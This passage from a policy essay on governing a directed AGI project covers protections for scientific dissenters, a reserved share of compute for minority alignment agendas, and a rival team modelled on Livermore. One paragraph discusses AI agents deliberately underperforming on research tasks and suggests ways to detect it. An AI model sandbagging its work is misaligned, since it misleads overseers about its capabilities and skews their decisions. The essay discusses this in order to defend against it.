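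Retaliation can also take subtle forms that a rule against dismissal doesn't cover. Raymond Gallucci, an NRC scientist who filed three DPOs, told the Washington Post in 2017 that he had been left out of projects and working groups despite being the agency's expert on the subject. Troy Pruett, who directed reactor projects in one of the NRC's regions, reported that senior executives had compared DPOs to "nuclear bombs". In an AGI project, a manager could leave a dissenter's salary and title alone but remove their access to the latest model, so that they could no longer gather evidence.

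Inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside US agencies, provide only limited protection. According to the NRC's own study, the agency's inspector general may decline a complaint about reprisal or refer it back to the managers involved. In 2012, Lawrence Criscione, an NRC engineer who thought the agency was ignoring the danger to a reactor downstream of a large dam, sent Congress an unclassified report about it. The inspector general referred Criscione for criminal prosecution. The prosecutor declined to bring a case, and Criscione was still at the agency when POGO published its review in 2020.

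### When leaders only have to reply

The State Department's Dissent Channel requires less of leaders. It dates from the Vietnam War, when the department wanted franker advice and fewer leaks. According to *The State Department Dissent Channel*, a history from AFSA, the diplomats' professional association, the first instructions in November 1971 did not require the department to act on a dissent. The chair of the Open Forum, an internal discussion group, objected and wanted a named office to respond to each recommendation. In 1972 the department gave this task to its Policy Planning Staff, which still has it.

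A US diplomat can use the State Department's Dissent Channel to send a message past every supervisor to the top of the department, and usually gets a reply within 60 days. There is no panel or appeal, and the reply may just repeat existing policy. About five years after the invasion of Iraq, Joseph Cassidy used the channel to challenge the US embassy's political strategy there. He told the Project On Government Oversight that he did not recall a formal reply, and that staff later said his memo had merit but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks". Some dissents have had more effect. In 2013 David Holmes criticised the department's overlapping offices for Afghanistan and Pakistan, and his message reached the secretary of state and led to a reassessment.

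Few people use the channel. Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* cites internal records of just over 200 messages between 1971 and 1995, or about eight a year. The rules forbid reprisals, but the department has not always punished them seriously. In 1994 Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, retaliated against two subordinates who had used the channel to oppose a visa decision. The inspector general confirmed the retaliation, and the secretary of state reprimanded Smith but let her keep her job.

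Employees also need someone independent to hear their complaints. In 1978 a State Department board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Australia, and removed several poor ratings from Purcell's file. *State Department appeals board, now with limited authority, gains new members* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the Trump administration recently limited the appeals board's power to challenge removals and other personnel actions, arguing that the secretary has the final say. A charter can avoid this by sending appeals to a body outside the project whose powers the project's leaders can't change.

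A duty to reply may be all that is possible in foreign policy, because no panel of experts can determine what a country's war aims should be. Alignment disputes are partly about facts, so a project can settle some of them by experiment. A panel could not, within a few months, resolve disagreements like those in *TASTE* about future AI systems and research priorities. But it could at least identify the claims that the project can test and have them tested before the next run.

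### Speaking through a surrogate

The NRC lets dissenters keep their identity confidential by giving an unsigned statement to a manager or to the official who runs the programme. If the recipient agrees to act as a surrogate, they file the statement and pass questions and answers between the panel and the dissenter. This lets the panel test the argument properly without knowing whose it is, which an anonymous note wouldn't allow. POGO found no other agency with this arrangement.

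Confidentiality is harder to maintain in a small specialist team. The NRC normally expects a dissenter to have discussed the problem with managers, so those managers can probably guess who filed the statement. A list of preferred panel members is another clue. When the NRC released its reprisal study in 2018, it blacked out the response rates and answers in a survey of dissenters because there were so few dissenters that readers might have identified individuals.

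An alignment team could be so small that anonymity gives a dissenter little protection. If only two people ran the experiment behind a dissent, a manager could narrow the dissenter down to those two. A vindictive manager could also cut the whole team's compute without finding out who complained.

A project can reduce the problem by letting more people see the evidence. If 60 researchers can read the experiment logs, any of them could have noticed the flaw. The surrogate could also ask someone outside the team to repeat the experiment, so the case no longer depends on the original researcher. But wider access increases the risk of leaks, which a secret project may not accept. The charter should therefore protect dissenters even when everyone knows who they are.

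### Two public letters in 2025

Some government scientists have given up on internal channels and signed public letters. In June 2025 more than 300 NIH employees, most of them anonymous, sent the Bethesda Declaration to the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya. The letter protested against cancelled grants and political interference in research. Bhattacharya said that it contained misconceptions but that respectful dissent was productive, and he later met some of the signatories. In November the agency placed Jenna Norton, one of the main organisers, on administrative leave.

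Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency published a similar declaration at the end of June 2025. Within days the agency placed about 140 signatories on leave while it investigated them. It later fired several and suspended others without pay, and it accused the signatories of undermining the government's agenda.

These letters concerned policy and politics as well as science, so they are an imperfect guide to how an AGI project would treat a technical objection. But they show that a leader's praise for dissent is weak protection. A chief scientist could also describe an attack on the project's main approach as disloyalty to a national mission, especially during a race with another country. The charter should define protected dissent by its subject and the procedure the dissenter followed, and state that the dissenter's presumed motives are irrelevant. The NRC directive already instructs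 panels to disregard motives.

### Appointing a critic

A project could try to avoid these problems by paying someone to argue against its main approach. A devil's advocate needs no courage, because criticism is part of the job. But experiments suggest that people respond differently to a critic who believes the argument than to one assigned to make it.

In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone had been told to play devil's advocate. They tested three versions of the role, including one in which the group knew that the advocate actually held the assigned view. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three. In a related experiment, Nemeth and colleagues found signs that a devil's advocate led people to think of more support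 for their original view.

In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three to choose between options. In some groups all three members started with the same preference, while in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The psychologists then measured how strongly each group favoured new information that supported its choice. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than the devil's advocate did.

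Small groups with a short task differ greatly from scientists who have spent years on a research programme. Appointed critics can also be useful. A 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's plan alone. An AGI project could reasonably assign someone to attack every safety case, since a critic can find a gap in an argument without believing in a rival one.

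An appointed critic is a poor replacement for someone who believes in another paradigm. A believer knows which results would be surprising and may spend months on an experiment that seems pointless to everyone else, while an appointed critic can stop when the meeting ends. If the project has money for only one of them, it should keep the believer.

### What AI whistleblower law would cover

Several laws and proposals now address AI whistleblowers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In the EU, the general whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The table shows whether each would protect a researcher who says only that the main line will not work.

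| Law or bill | Whom it covers | What they can report | Does it protect this researcher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees of frontier AI developers who assess or manage critical safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Probably not |
| Federal bill, as introduced | Employees and contractors | Security lapses, breaches of federal AI law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Probably not |
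| EU rules | Workers, contractors and others with a work-related connection | Breaches of the AI Act | No, unless the approach also breaks the act |

The researcher might qualify for protection under SB 53 by making a stronger claim, such as that the next model could escape human control and that none of the project's tests would detect it. This gives a worried scientist a reason to exaggerate. Someone who thinks a method has a 20% chance of failing should be able to say so without calling it an imminent catastrophe.

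Hastings-Woodhouse discusses a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. That would help scientists who report uncertain dangers, but perhaps not one who thinks the project's main line of research is a harmless dead end. That scientist could still be right about something important, because a project that spends three years on a dead end has less time to find a safe approach.

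A directed project might also fall outside these laws. California probably couldn't enforce SB 53 against a federal agency, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems built solely for defence or national security. An international laboratory might have legal immunity, as CERN does, so its staff could not rely on national employment courts. In each case the charter would have to protect scientists who disagree through its own rules and staff contracts.

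### Model charter terms

The following terms would cover employees and contractors who contest a scientific decision, including a draft plan for a training run. They include a panel and a surrogate, as the NRC's process does, but allow much less time.

1. Deadline for a reply. A panel of three people outside the chief scientist's chain of command, one of them from the dissenter's list, must report within 30 days. The chief scientist must answer each of its findings in writing within another 14 days. The dissenter may then appeal to the review board, which has 21 days to rule.
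2. Access to data. The dissenter and the panel may examine the logs, test results and model versions behind the disputed decision. If security rules prevent this, a cleared member of the review board must examine the material for them.
3. A right to one test. If the panel finds that an experiment could change the decision, the project must run it before the next major training run, using up to $2 million of compute. Both sides must write down beforehand which results would support them. The deadline for the chief scientist's answer then starts when the results arrive.
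4. Job protection. Until the end of the second major training run after the filing, the project may not dismiss or demote the dissenter, or reduce their pay, compute or access to models, without the review board's consent. The project has to prove that its reasons have nothing to do with the dissent.

In the worked example, a researcher who files in month 12 would receive the panel's report in month 13. If the experiment took two months, the results would arrive in month 15, the chief scientist would answer by the middle of that month, and the board would rule early in month 16. That would leave about four months to change the third run. Ten such tests a year would cost $20 million, or 1% of the project's annual spending on alignment compute.

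A scientist could file a weak dissent to avoid a deserved dismissal. The review board can check for this in performance records from before the filing. A more common problem would be a sincere scientist who loses and refuses to accept the decision. The NRC expects dissenters to carry out their assigned work even if they still disagree, and it won't reopen the same issue without significant new information. An AGI project could adopt both rules, but it should treat each new model as new information if the dissent concerned how the method would perform on more capable systems.

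## Reserving money and compute for minority agendas

A dissenter with the right to one $2 million test can check a claim about the main line but can't develop an alternative. Developing one takes a team, several years and a budget that the chief scientist can't take back after a disappointing quarter. A reserved share, which is a fixed part of the project's money or compute that the chief scientist can't move to the main line, would provide that budget.

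The obvious objection to a reserve is that it funds research the project's best-informed scientist considers unpromising, and that scientist may well be right. To justify the reserve, a drafter needs reason to think that capable people who follow the evidence could still give up on the better option too soon.

### How scientists can abandon the better option

Kevin Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, applied an economic model of learning to science. Philosophers call it a bandit model, after the one-armed bandit, because the scientists are like gamblers who have to find the best slot machine by playing. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains how the model works and tests its limits.

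Suppose ten teams can each use one of two methods. They all know that method A works 50% of the time. Method B is new, and they know only that it works either 51% or 49% of the time. In fact it works 51% of the time. Each team starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better, and the model then repeats three steps.

1. Each team uses the method it currently thinks is better 1,000 times and counts the successes.
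2. It shares the count with the teams it is in contact with.
3. Every team that sees a count revises its confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

Usually the teams that use B collect enough successes to convince everyone else. But suppose nine teams start out favouring A, and the tenth is 70% confident in B. The tenth team tries B and gets only 485 successes. Bad luck will make B do this badly or worse about 6% of the time. A count of 485 is about 3.3 times as likely if B is the worse method, so the team's confidence falls from 70% to 41%, and it switches to A. Nobody is now using B, and using A provides no evidence about B, so all ten teams will stay with the worse method permanently. If more teams had favoured B, a run of bad results that they all saw could have had the same effect.

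Nobody in this model is biased or afraid of a manager. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, give a real example that Zollman also used. In the early twentieth century, scientists disagreed about whether acid or bacteria caused stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 study convinced them that bacteria could not live in the stomach, so they settled on acid. The study was flawed, but Robin Warren and Barry Marshall did not overturn it until the 1980s. A directed AGI project that made the same kind of mistake would have ten months to correct it before its next training run.

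*Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) models scientists who are rewarded for doing the same as their colleagues, so a scientist may privately believe one option is better and still use the other. In general, this reward made the community less likely to agree on the right answer. A directed project could put its staff under strong pressure of this kind, because the chief scientist influences their contracts.

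### How far the models apply

Zollman's best-known result was that scientists who communicate less are more likely to reach the right answer, since one team's misleading results don't reach everyone at once. Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings and found this benefit only when the problem was hard. Zollman had set the better method's success rate at 50.1% and the other's at 50%. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials per round, the benefit shrank to less than two percentage points when the better method worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%.

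Communicating less made larger communities only slightly more accurate and much slower. In one set of simulations, 100 scientists who all shared their results reached the right answer 99% of the time, after an average of 20 rounds. When each scientist shared results with only two others, the group was always right but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

A drafter therefore shouldn't use these models as a reason to hide one team's results from another. But the criticism does little to weaken the case for a reserve. Rosenstock and colleagues say all the models they discuss support the need for a temporary variety of beliefs. They also suggest better ways to maintain it than hiding results, such as having some researchers keep investigating a theory after it starts to look less promising. A reserve funds some teams to do this while everyone continues to share data.

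Learning is hard in these models when there are few researchers, little data per round and only a small difference between the options. A project with six agendas and a major training run every ten months probably meets the first two conditions, but nobody knows how much its agendas differ in quality. Rosenstock and colleagues also warn that the models are too simple for us to know which real communities they describe. For example, every team in the model agrees on what counts as a success, but alignment researchers often don't. This kind of disagreement might keep independent scientists working on several approaches for years, but in a directed project the chief scientist can end it by choosing the standard of evidence.

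Experiments on groups of people provide some further support. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, a review of experiments and several kinds of models, concludes that groups find better solutions, but more slowly, if they keep pursuing different ideas for a while. The exceptions are mostly simple problems and groups whose members have conflicting incentives. The second exception could apply to an AGI project, because teams that compete for the same compute have a reason to hide their weak results. Guaranteeing each team a minimum amount of compute would reduce that incentive, though probably not remove it.

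In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) points out that exploration is a public good. Whoever tests an unpromising option bears the burden, and everyone learns from the result, so individuals tend to explore too little. In an AGI project, an ambitious researcher might sensibly join the main line of research and hope someone else keeps checking the alternatives.

### What a funder can do

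In models of scientific communities, many things preserve variety in research approaches, including stubborn scientists, distrust between groups and companies that keep their results secret. Wu and O'Connor rejected most of them as unworkable or unethical in practice. They recommend coordinating research through funding bodies, requiring companies to share their findings, and promoting the work of scholars whom their fields tend to ignore.

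Wu and O'Connor propose that funders give most of the money to the leading theory and smaller amounts to the others. Long-term grants would protect laboratories that work on unpopular theories, so that scientists with specialised equipment wouldn't have to keep switching topics. Wu and O'Connor also suggest compensating these scientists, who are less likely to get credit for a discovery.

Getting scientists to work on minority agendas may be difficult in universities, where no central body can tell them what to study. A directed AGI project avoids this problem because it can assign people to agendas. But the chief scientist would normally make those assignments, and the reserve exists because the chief scientist might be wrong. The charter should therefore fix the size of the reserve, and the review board should choose which agendas receive it.

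It is less clear whether the reserved share should stay constant. Some good strategies for the slot-machine problem spend a small fraction of tries on options that look worse, and shrink that fraction as evidence builds up. A project could copy them by cutting its reserve from 20% to 10% over five years. A constant share seems safer for alignment, because a method that works on the model from year one may fail on a more capable model in year four. Wu and O'Connor add that some problems need more exploration than the slot-machine problem suggests, because an early choice can make a better solution unreachable.

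Funding several competing theories also has drawbacks. Money spent on a poor theory can't go to a good one, and a community that stays divided too long may never agree. A reserve therefore needs rules for when support ends, as well as protection from a chief scientist who wants to end it early.

### Why open competition isn't enough

A chief scientist might argue that a reserve is unnecessary if every agenda can apply for compute and a panel of experts picks the best proposals. Research funders have used this system for decades. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) reviews the evidence on how unconventional work fares under it.

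Some of the clearest evidence comes from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder. Its reviewers first score proposals separately, and a panel then meets to recommend the winners. Over ten years, novel and conventional proposals received about the same average scores. But after the panels met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to get funding than conventional ones with the same score and budget in the same round. The average funding rate was 21.4%, so 1,000 novel proposals would have received about 195 to 199 grants instead of 214. The individual scores showed no such penalty, which suggests that it arose in the group decision.

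Public funders show similar patterns. NIH was between 4% and 9.5% less likely to renew its standard grants when the first stage of the research had involved more risk. The European Research Council (ERC) was set up to fund high-risk research, but it was less likely to choose applicants who had published highly novel work. This effect was strongest for early-career applicants, unless they worked at a top institution. Applicants who were rejected in the second round but could apply again then did research that was less novel, apparently because they had learned that novelty hurt their chances. A researcher in a directed AGI project might learn the same lesson faster, because they would have no other funder to try.

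These penalties are small for a single decision, but they can compound. Suppose a minority agenda has to compete for compute before each of the five training runs after the first, and each time its chance of winning is 8% lower than that of an equally good conventional rival. It would be about a third less likely than the rival to win all five times (0.92⁵ ≈ 0.66).

Reviewers may have had good reasons for some of these rejections, since a novel idea can be wrong. Franzoni and Veugelers accept that many novel proposals have no potential for a breakthrough. The studies also apply imperfectly to alignment, where a minority agenda may be old and unfashionable rather than new. But new and unfashionable research can both be hard to defend to a panel that wants consensus.

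The scoring system can add to the problem if reviewers give each proposal a single mark from 1 to 6, because a 5% chance of solving alignment might get the same mark as a near-certain small improvement. A board that sees only the marks can't tell the two proposals apart. Asking reviewers to score the chance of success and the value of success separately would fix this with little extra work.

Minority researchers may also do well at first and then drop out. *Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated research communities in which AI agents played scientists who chose topics, submitted papers and applied for grants. After ten simulated years, 41% of the scientists who moved into distant topics were still active, compared with about 53% of those who stayed closer to their earlier work. The explorers had initially been more likely to stay active, but they had less success in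 publishing and winning grants, which eventually drove more of them out. Communities with many explorers began with a wide range of topics and later lost much of it. Because these careers were simulated, the percentages are weak evidence about real ones. Still, the pattern suggests that a drafter should guarantee the reserve for the full term of the charter, not just for a first year in which minority agendas may look promising.

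### Lotteries, golden tickets and separate programmes

Funders have tried several ways to help proposals that divide a panel. With a golden ticket, each panel member can fund one proposal per round, whatever the others think. In a partial lottery, the panel removes the weak proposals and draws at random from the rest, or uses the draw only to break ties. The Swiss National Science Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the British Academy all use partial lotteries. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, simulations suggest that golden tickets, and sometimes partial lotteries, could reduce the penalty for novelty. Researchers are still testing whether they do in practice.

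Golden tickets would suit a project with a five-member review board and five minority agendas, because each member could choose one agenda for the reserve without needing a majority. If no more than two members came from any one paradigm and each chose an agenda from their own, the reserve would cover at least three paradigms. The main risk is that members would choose their friends' agendas, so they should have to give written reasons and disclose any past work with the team.

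Lotteries make more sense for small projects. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* simulated 50 years of decisions by a central funder that could support any of thousands of possible projects. One version imitated peer review by choosing the most promising projects among those similar to past work, and another chose at random. A third split its choices evenly between the two methods, using the lottery for projects unlike anything the community had tried. The pure lottery and the mixed system both beat peer review when there were at least 10,000 possible projects and discoveries could change the value of other research.

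When Avin let reviewers accurately judge projects further from past work, peer review caught up with the pure lottery, while the mixed system kept its lead somewhat longer. The simulation treated all scientists as equally skilled, and Avin warns against basing policy on a single idealised model.

An AGI project with six agendas has too few for a lottery among them to make sense. But it could set aside a tenth of the reserve, or $30 million a year in the worked example, for small proposals that no existing team would support, and choose by lottery among those that passed a basic check. This would also give new agendas a way to get funding. The bandit model leaves out new agendas because its scientists know all their options from the start.

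Separate programmes for risky research have had mixed results. NIH created four, but they receive only about 0.15% of the money it gives to outside researchers, and roughly 5% of applicants succeed. From 1990 to 2006, NSF officials could award small exploratory grants without outside review. An evaluation found that the programme was very good at producing transformative research, yet officials used only a small part of the available money. The ERC now describes its mission as supporting excellent research in general. A reserve for minority agendas could similarly shrink because its managers are reluctant to spend it or because its purpose gradually changes.

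### OpenAI's promise of 20%

The best-known attempt to reserve compute for alignment began in July 2023, when OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the work 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", over the next four years. Jan Leike, who ran alignment research, and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led the team.

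Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Kahn (2024) then reported in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that the team had never received anything close to 20%. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more processors.

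One of them said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until the final year. The accounts are anonymous, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures that would confirm or refute them. The team closed after ten of the promised 48 months, so until then the company could have said it still had time to deliver.

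The team was the company's flagship alignment effort, with a public promise behind it and the chief scientist, Sutskever, as one of its leaders. But Sutskever had supported Sam Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023 and lost his board seat when Altman returned. A minority agenda in a directed AGI project would probably start with less powerful allies, so its share of money and compute shouldn't depend on having powerful ones.

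### Writing a share that the project has to deliver

The charter should first define what the reserved share is a percentage of. OpenAI's promise referred to the compute it had secured by July 2023. If a project promises 20% of its current compute and its total then doubles every year, the promised amount will be only 2.5% of the total after three years. The charter should therefore base the share on the compute the project has in each period.

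A chief scientist could also shrink the base by relabelling work. In the worked example, a 15% reserve is $300 million of the $2 billion a year for alignment compute, which excludes the major training runs. If the chief scientist reclassifies $500 million of main-line experiments as preparation for a training run, the reserve falls to $225 million without any open cut. To prevent this, the charter could guarantee 15% or $300 million, whichever is greater. It should also give minority teams the same generation of processors and the same internal prices as the main line.

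It would be better to set the amount owed to the minority agendas for each interval between training runs than for the full five years. If the project promised $1.5 billion over five years, it could deliver most of it after the sixth and final run had begun in month 50. At the same rate of $300 million a year, it would owe the agendas $250 million every ten months, or $50 million each. It should not be able to start the next run until it had delivered that amount.

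If main-line jobs always go first, minority teams may get their full share of compute at night, in short pieces, or after the decision they wanted to influence. The charter should guarantee their jobs priority on part of the system so that main-line jobs can't interrupt them. Some experiments need many processors at once, so teams should also be able to save up and trade their time. A team entitled to 15% of the alignment processors for ten weeks could instead use half of them for three weeks. The teams also need access to the latest models, since more compute won't help them find out what is happening inside a model they aren't allowed to study.

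Someone outside the chief scientist's chain of command should measure what each team receives. An auditor can do this from the records kept by the software that assigns jobs to processors, without taking a position on alignment. The auditor should report monthly to the review board, listing each team's requests, refusals and waiting times. If a team gets less than its share, the project should make up the shortfall from the main line's next allocation. If a team doesn't use its share, the board should find out why before giving it to anyone else, because the team may lack the staff or model access to use it.

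A reserve could become a limit on what minority agendas receive. Once they have their 15%, the chief scientist may refuse every further request on the grounds that they already have their own money. The charter should state that the share is a minimum and that minority teams may compete for the rest on equal terms.

### Why compute matters more than posts

A charter could instead protect staff positions, for example by guaranteeing each minority agenda ten researchers. This would have been reasonable when people did nearly all of the research, but AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision now do a growing share of it.

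Suppose each researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. A minority team of ten would then spend $6 million a year, a tenth of its $60 million, before running any large experiments. A main-line team of the same size with ten times the compute could use far more agents and try far more ideas, and guaranteeing the minority team's posts would not close that gap. The minority team still needs enough people to choose the questions, judge the answers and take over when an agent gets stuck. The charter should therefore guarantee a minimum staff as well as compute, but treat compute as more important.

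Agents may also help some agendas much more than others. If a team wants a model to stop telling users what they want to hear, an agent can try many changes to the model's training and score its answers after each one. This works only if the team has a way to measure progress. Teams that train models to behave better usually have such measures, and teams that seek formal proofs can have a computer check them. A team that is still trying to define its central question may have nothing for an agent to improve. It could then fall behind other teams with the same budget, even if its question is the most important. A board that compares agendas by results per dollar should take this into account.

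Agents might even do worse work on purpose. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models may already underperform deliberately in tests, and an agent could do the same in its research. Suppose a minority agenda tests whether models can hide their aims, and its agents complete only 10% of their tasks when they could have completed 16%. If the same gap applied to all of the agenda's work, $60 million would buy only as much progress as $37.5 million should. The board might then wrongly conclude that the agenda itself was weak. Nobody knows how large this gap would be, but a project can check for one by giving agents the same task with and without a description of the agenda, and by having people repeat a sample of the failed work.

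### What a 15% share could achieve

In the worked example, a 15% share gives each of the five minority agendas $60 million a year and leaves the main line $1.7 billion. Suppose the main line would have a 60% chance of producing a safe system if it had all $2 billion, and a 58% chance with the smaller budget. Suppose also that each minority agenda has a 5% chance of working if the main line fails, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of the five works is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 22.6%. The project's total chance of success is:

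0.58 + 0.42 × (1 − 0.95⁵) ≈ 0.675

The reserve raises the chance of success from 60% to about 67.5%. This gain disappears if the agendas share a mistaken assumption and succeed or fail together.

| How the minority agendas are related | Chance that at least one works if the main line fails | Project's total chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| All five are independent | 22.6% | 67.5% |
| Three stand or fall together, the other two are independent | 14.3% | 64.0% |
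| All five stand or fall together | 5% | 60.1% |

If five agendas all succeed or fail together, the project spends $300 million a year for almost no gain. The board should therefore care more about how different the agendas are than how many there are. Franzoni and Veugelers similarly argue that a research portfolio spreads risk only if its projects' chances of success are not too closely related, though they warn that this can be hard to judge. The board could at least ask each team which assumptions would ruin its agenda if false, and avoid choosing five teams that give the same answer.

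Nobody can estimate these probabilities well, so it is more useful to know how far off they could be before the reserve did harm. If the five agendas are independent, the main line's chance could fall from 60% to about 48% before the reserve lowered the total chance of success. If the main line's chance falls only to 58%, the reserve breaks even when each independent agenda has about a 1% chance, or nearly 5% if all five succeed or fail together. A supporter of a strong chief scientist could reasonably argue that most minority agendas don't reach even 1%, in which case the reserve would be a mistake.

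The calculation leaves out some of the benefit. Even if a minority team never produces a safe system of its own, it may find the flaw in the main agenda in time to fix it. It could also keep the project from using a dangerous model, which would be worse than an ordinary failure.

The calculation is also too optimistic because it assumes that the project will recognise a successful minority agenda and switch to it. If the project does so only half the time, the total for five independent agendas falls from 67.5% to about 62.8%.

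## Placing a rival team under a separate director

A minority team with a guaranteed $60 million a year still works for the chief scientist, who can reassign its best people, dismiss its results as the wrong kind of evidence, or merge it with a main-line team that does similar work. A charter could prevent this by taking one team out of the chief scientist's chain of command and giving it its own director.

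The rival director would hire the team's staff, control its compute and choose its standards of evidence. The director would report directly to the politicians or officials in charge of the project, so the chief scientist could criticise the rival team but not close or absorb it. This arrangement costs more than a reserved share, and a project could probably afford only one such team. The United States tried something very similar with nuclear weapons.

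### How Livermore began

When the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in August 1949, Los Alamos was the only US laboratory that designed nuclear weapons. Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked there during World War II, wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which can be far more powerful than an atomic bomb. President Truman approved its development in January 1950, but Teller thought Los Alamos was doing too little.

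Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, had written a negative report on the hydrogen bomb's prospects. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Teller and the physicist John Wheeler replied in 1950 that Los Alamos might be unable to answer all the important questions, and that Wheeler and others might need a second laboratory at Princeton. Bradbury apparently believed Teller was trying to create a competitor. Teller later left Los Alamos and openly campaigned for a competing laboratory.

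The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons development, resisted a second laboratory. Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, calls the traditional account of this dispute partisan and incomplete. In that account, Teller and the Air Force fought a complacent AEC that wanted above all to protect Los Alamos. There were good arguments against a second laboratory. The Los Alamos hydrogen bomb programme was short of staff in 1950, and a new laboratory might have competed for the same specialists. Los Alamos also overcame the main obstacle without a rival. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design principle in March 1951, and Los Alamos tested the first hydrogen bomb in November 1952.

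When the AEC wouldn't agree to a second laboratory, Teller sought support elsewhere. According to Physics and History's *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020), the Air Force backed the idea in late 1951, and its chief scientist, David Griggs, got Teller a meeting with the Secretary of Defense in March 1952. Most dissenting scientists don't have an ally like Griggs, so a charter should give the rival director the right to such meetings.

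The AEC also gave way because Ernest Lawrence, who ran the University of California's Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, offered a cheap solution. Lawrence was building a giant particle accelerator at a former naval air station in Livermore, about 40 miles away. The accelerator never ran reliably and the AEC soon cancelled it, but the site was ready to use. A team of young Berkeley physicists had also impressed the AEC with their measurements of a test explosion in 1951. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, and Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, had been the leading opponents of a second laboratory, but later testified that this team and site had changed their minds.

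Livermore opened in September 1952 with 123 staff and a planned first-year budget of $600,000. Its director, Herbert York, had received his doctorate only three years earlier. The University of California managed both Livermore and Los Alamos, but each had its own director. The National Academies' 2015 study describes Livermore as chartered to pursue deliberately different designs. According to Hacker's archival account, however, York at first expected to support Los Alamos, mostly with measurements, and nobody had defined Livermore's mission precisely.

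### Three failed tests and a missile warhead

Livermore's inexperienced designers tried ideas that Los Alamos had passed over. *Science & Technology Review* (2002), the laboratory's own magazine, reports that their first test, on 31 March 1953, was a fizzle. The next two were also fizzles. Bartman (2023), in *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*, an article published by Los Alamos, says that Los Alamos scientists were gleeful.

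The government kept funding Livermore while its designs were failing. Before its first successes in 1955, the laboratory already had more than a thousand staff, and its annual budget had doubled to $14 million. According to Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998), it remained a fairly marginal weapons designer until June 1957, when the Navy chose it to design the warhead for Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. Teller had told a naval conference in 1956 that Livermore could make a one-megaton warhead for such a missile within five years. The warhead would have to be less than a tenth of the size of any earlier weapon that powerful. The Navy deployed the warhead in 1960, and by the end of the decade Livermore had designed most of the warheads in the US strategic stockpile.

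If Bradbury had controlled Livermore, he could reasonably have closed it after three failures. Its separate director and budget gave it time to improve, but it needed at least 28 months to produce a successful design. At that pace, a rival team founded at the start of the worked example would have its first success around month 28, just before the fourth training run. If the project founded the team only after someone found the flaw in month 12, its first success would come around month 40, when the fifth run begins. A drafter who wants a rival team should therefore set it up from the beginning.

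### Rival designs or mutual checking

At Congress's request, the National Academies independently assessed competition between the laboratories in *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). The report counted more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War and credited them with smaller warheads and better safety systems. It concluded that independent teams were valuable when they used different methods on the same problems, and recommended that both laboratories keep their own design teams.

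The committee based its conclusions on discussions with laboratory experts and its members' experience, and it had no single-laboratory programme for comparison. The agency that oversees the laboratories supported the study. At the House Armed Services Committee hearing *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition* (2016), Paul Peercy, the study committee's co-chair, said that all its members agreed with the report but some of its outside reviewers did not fully support the conclusions. One dispute was over the report's call for new competitions in which the laboratories would build prototypes that never entered the stockpile.

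During the Cold War, the main benefit of having a second laboratory probably came from rival designs. The United States carried out 1,032 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, so each laboratory could explode a weapon to find out whether it worked. The laboratories reviewed each other's work less often and less formally than they do now, although Peercy told Congress that such reviews became more common after Livermore's early failures. Since testing stopped, the laboratories have relied much more on checking each other's work.

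An AGI project would be more like the weapons laboratories after 1992, because it couldn't safely test for a loss of control by letting one happen. Checking would therefore matter more than it did in the 1950s. It would also be harder than it is for those laboratories, which can compare their calculations with decades of test results.

In the 1980s, Livermore scientists were developing an x-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which Teller and others promoted as a defence against missiles. Los Alamos scientists showed that the concept was infeasible. They had access to the secret work, knew enough to judge it and did not depend on Livermore for their jobs. An AGI project would need people with the same access, expertise and independence if its chief scientist became attached to a flawed alignment method.

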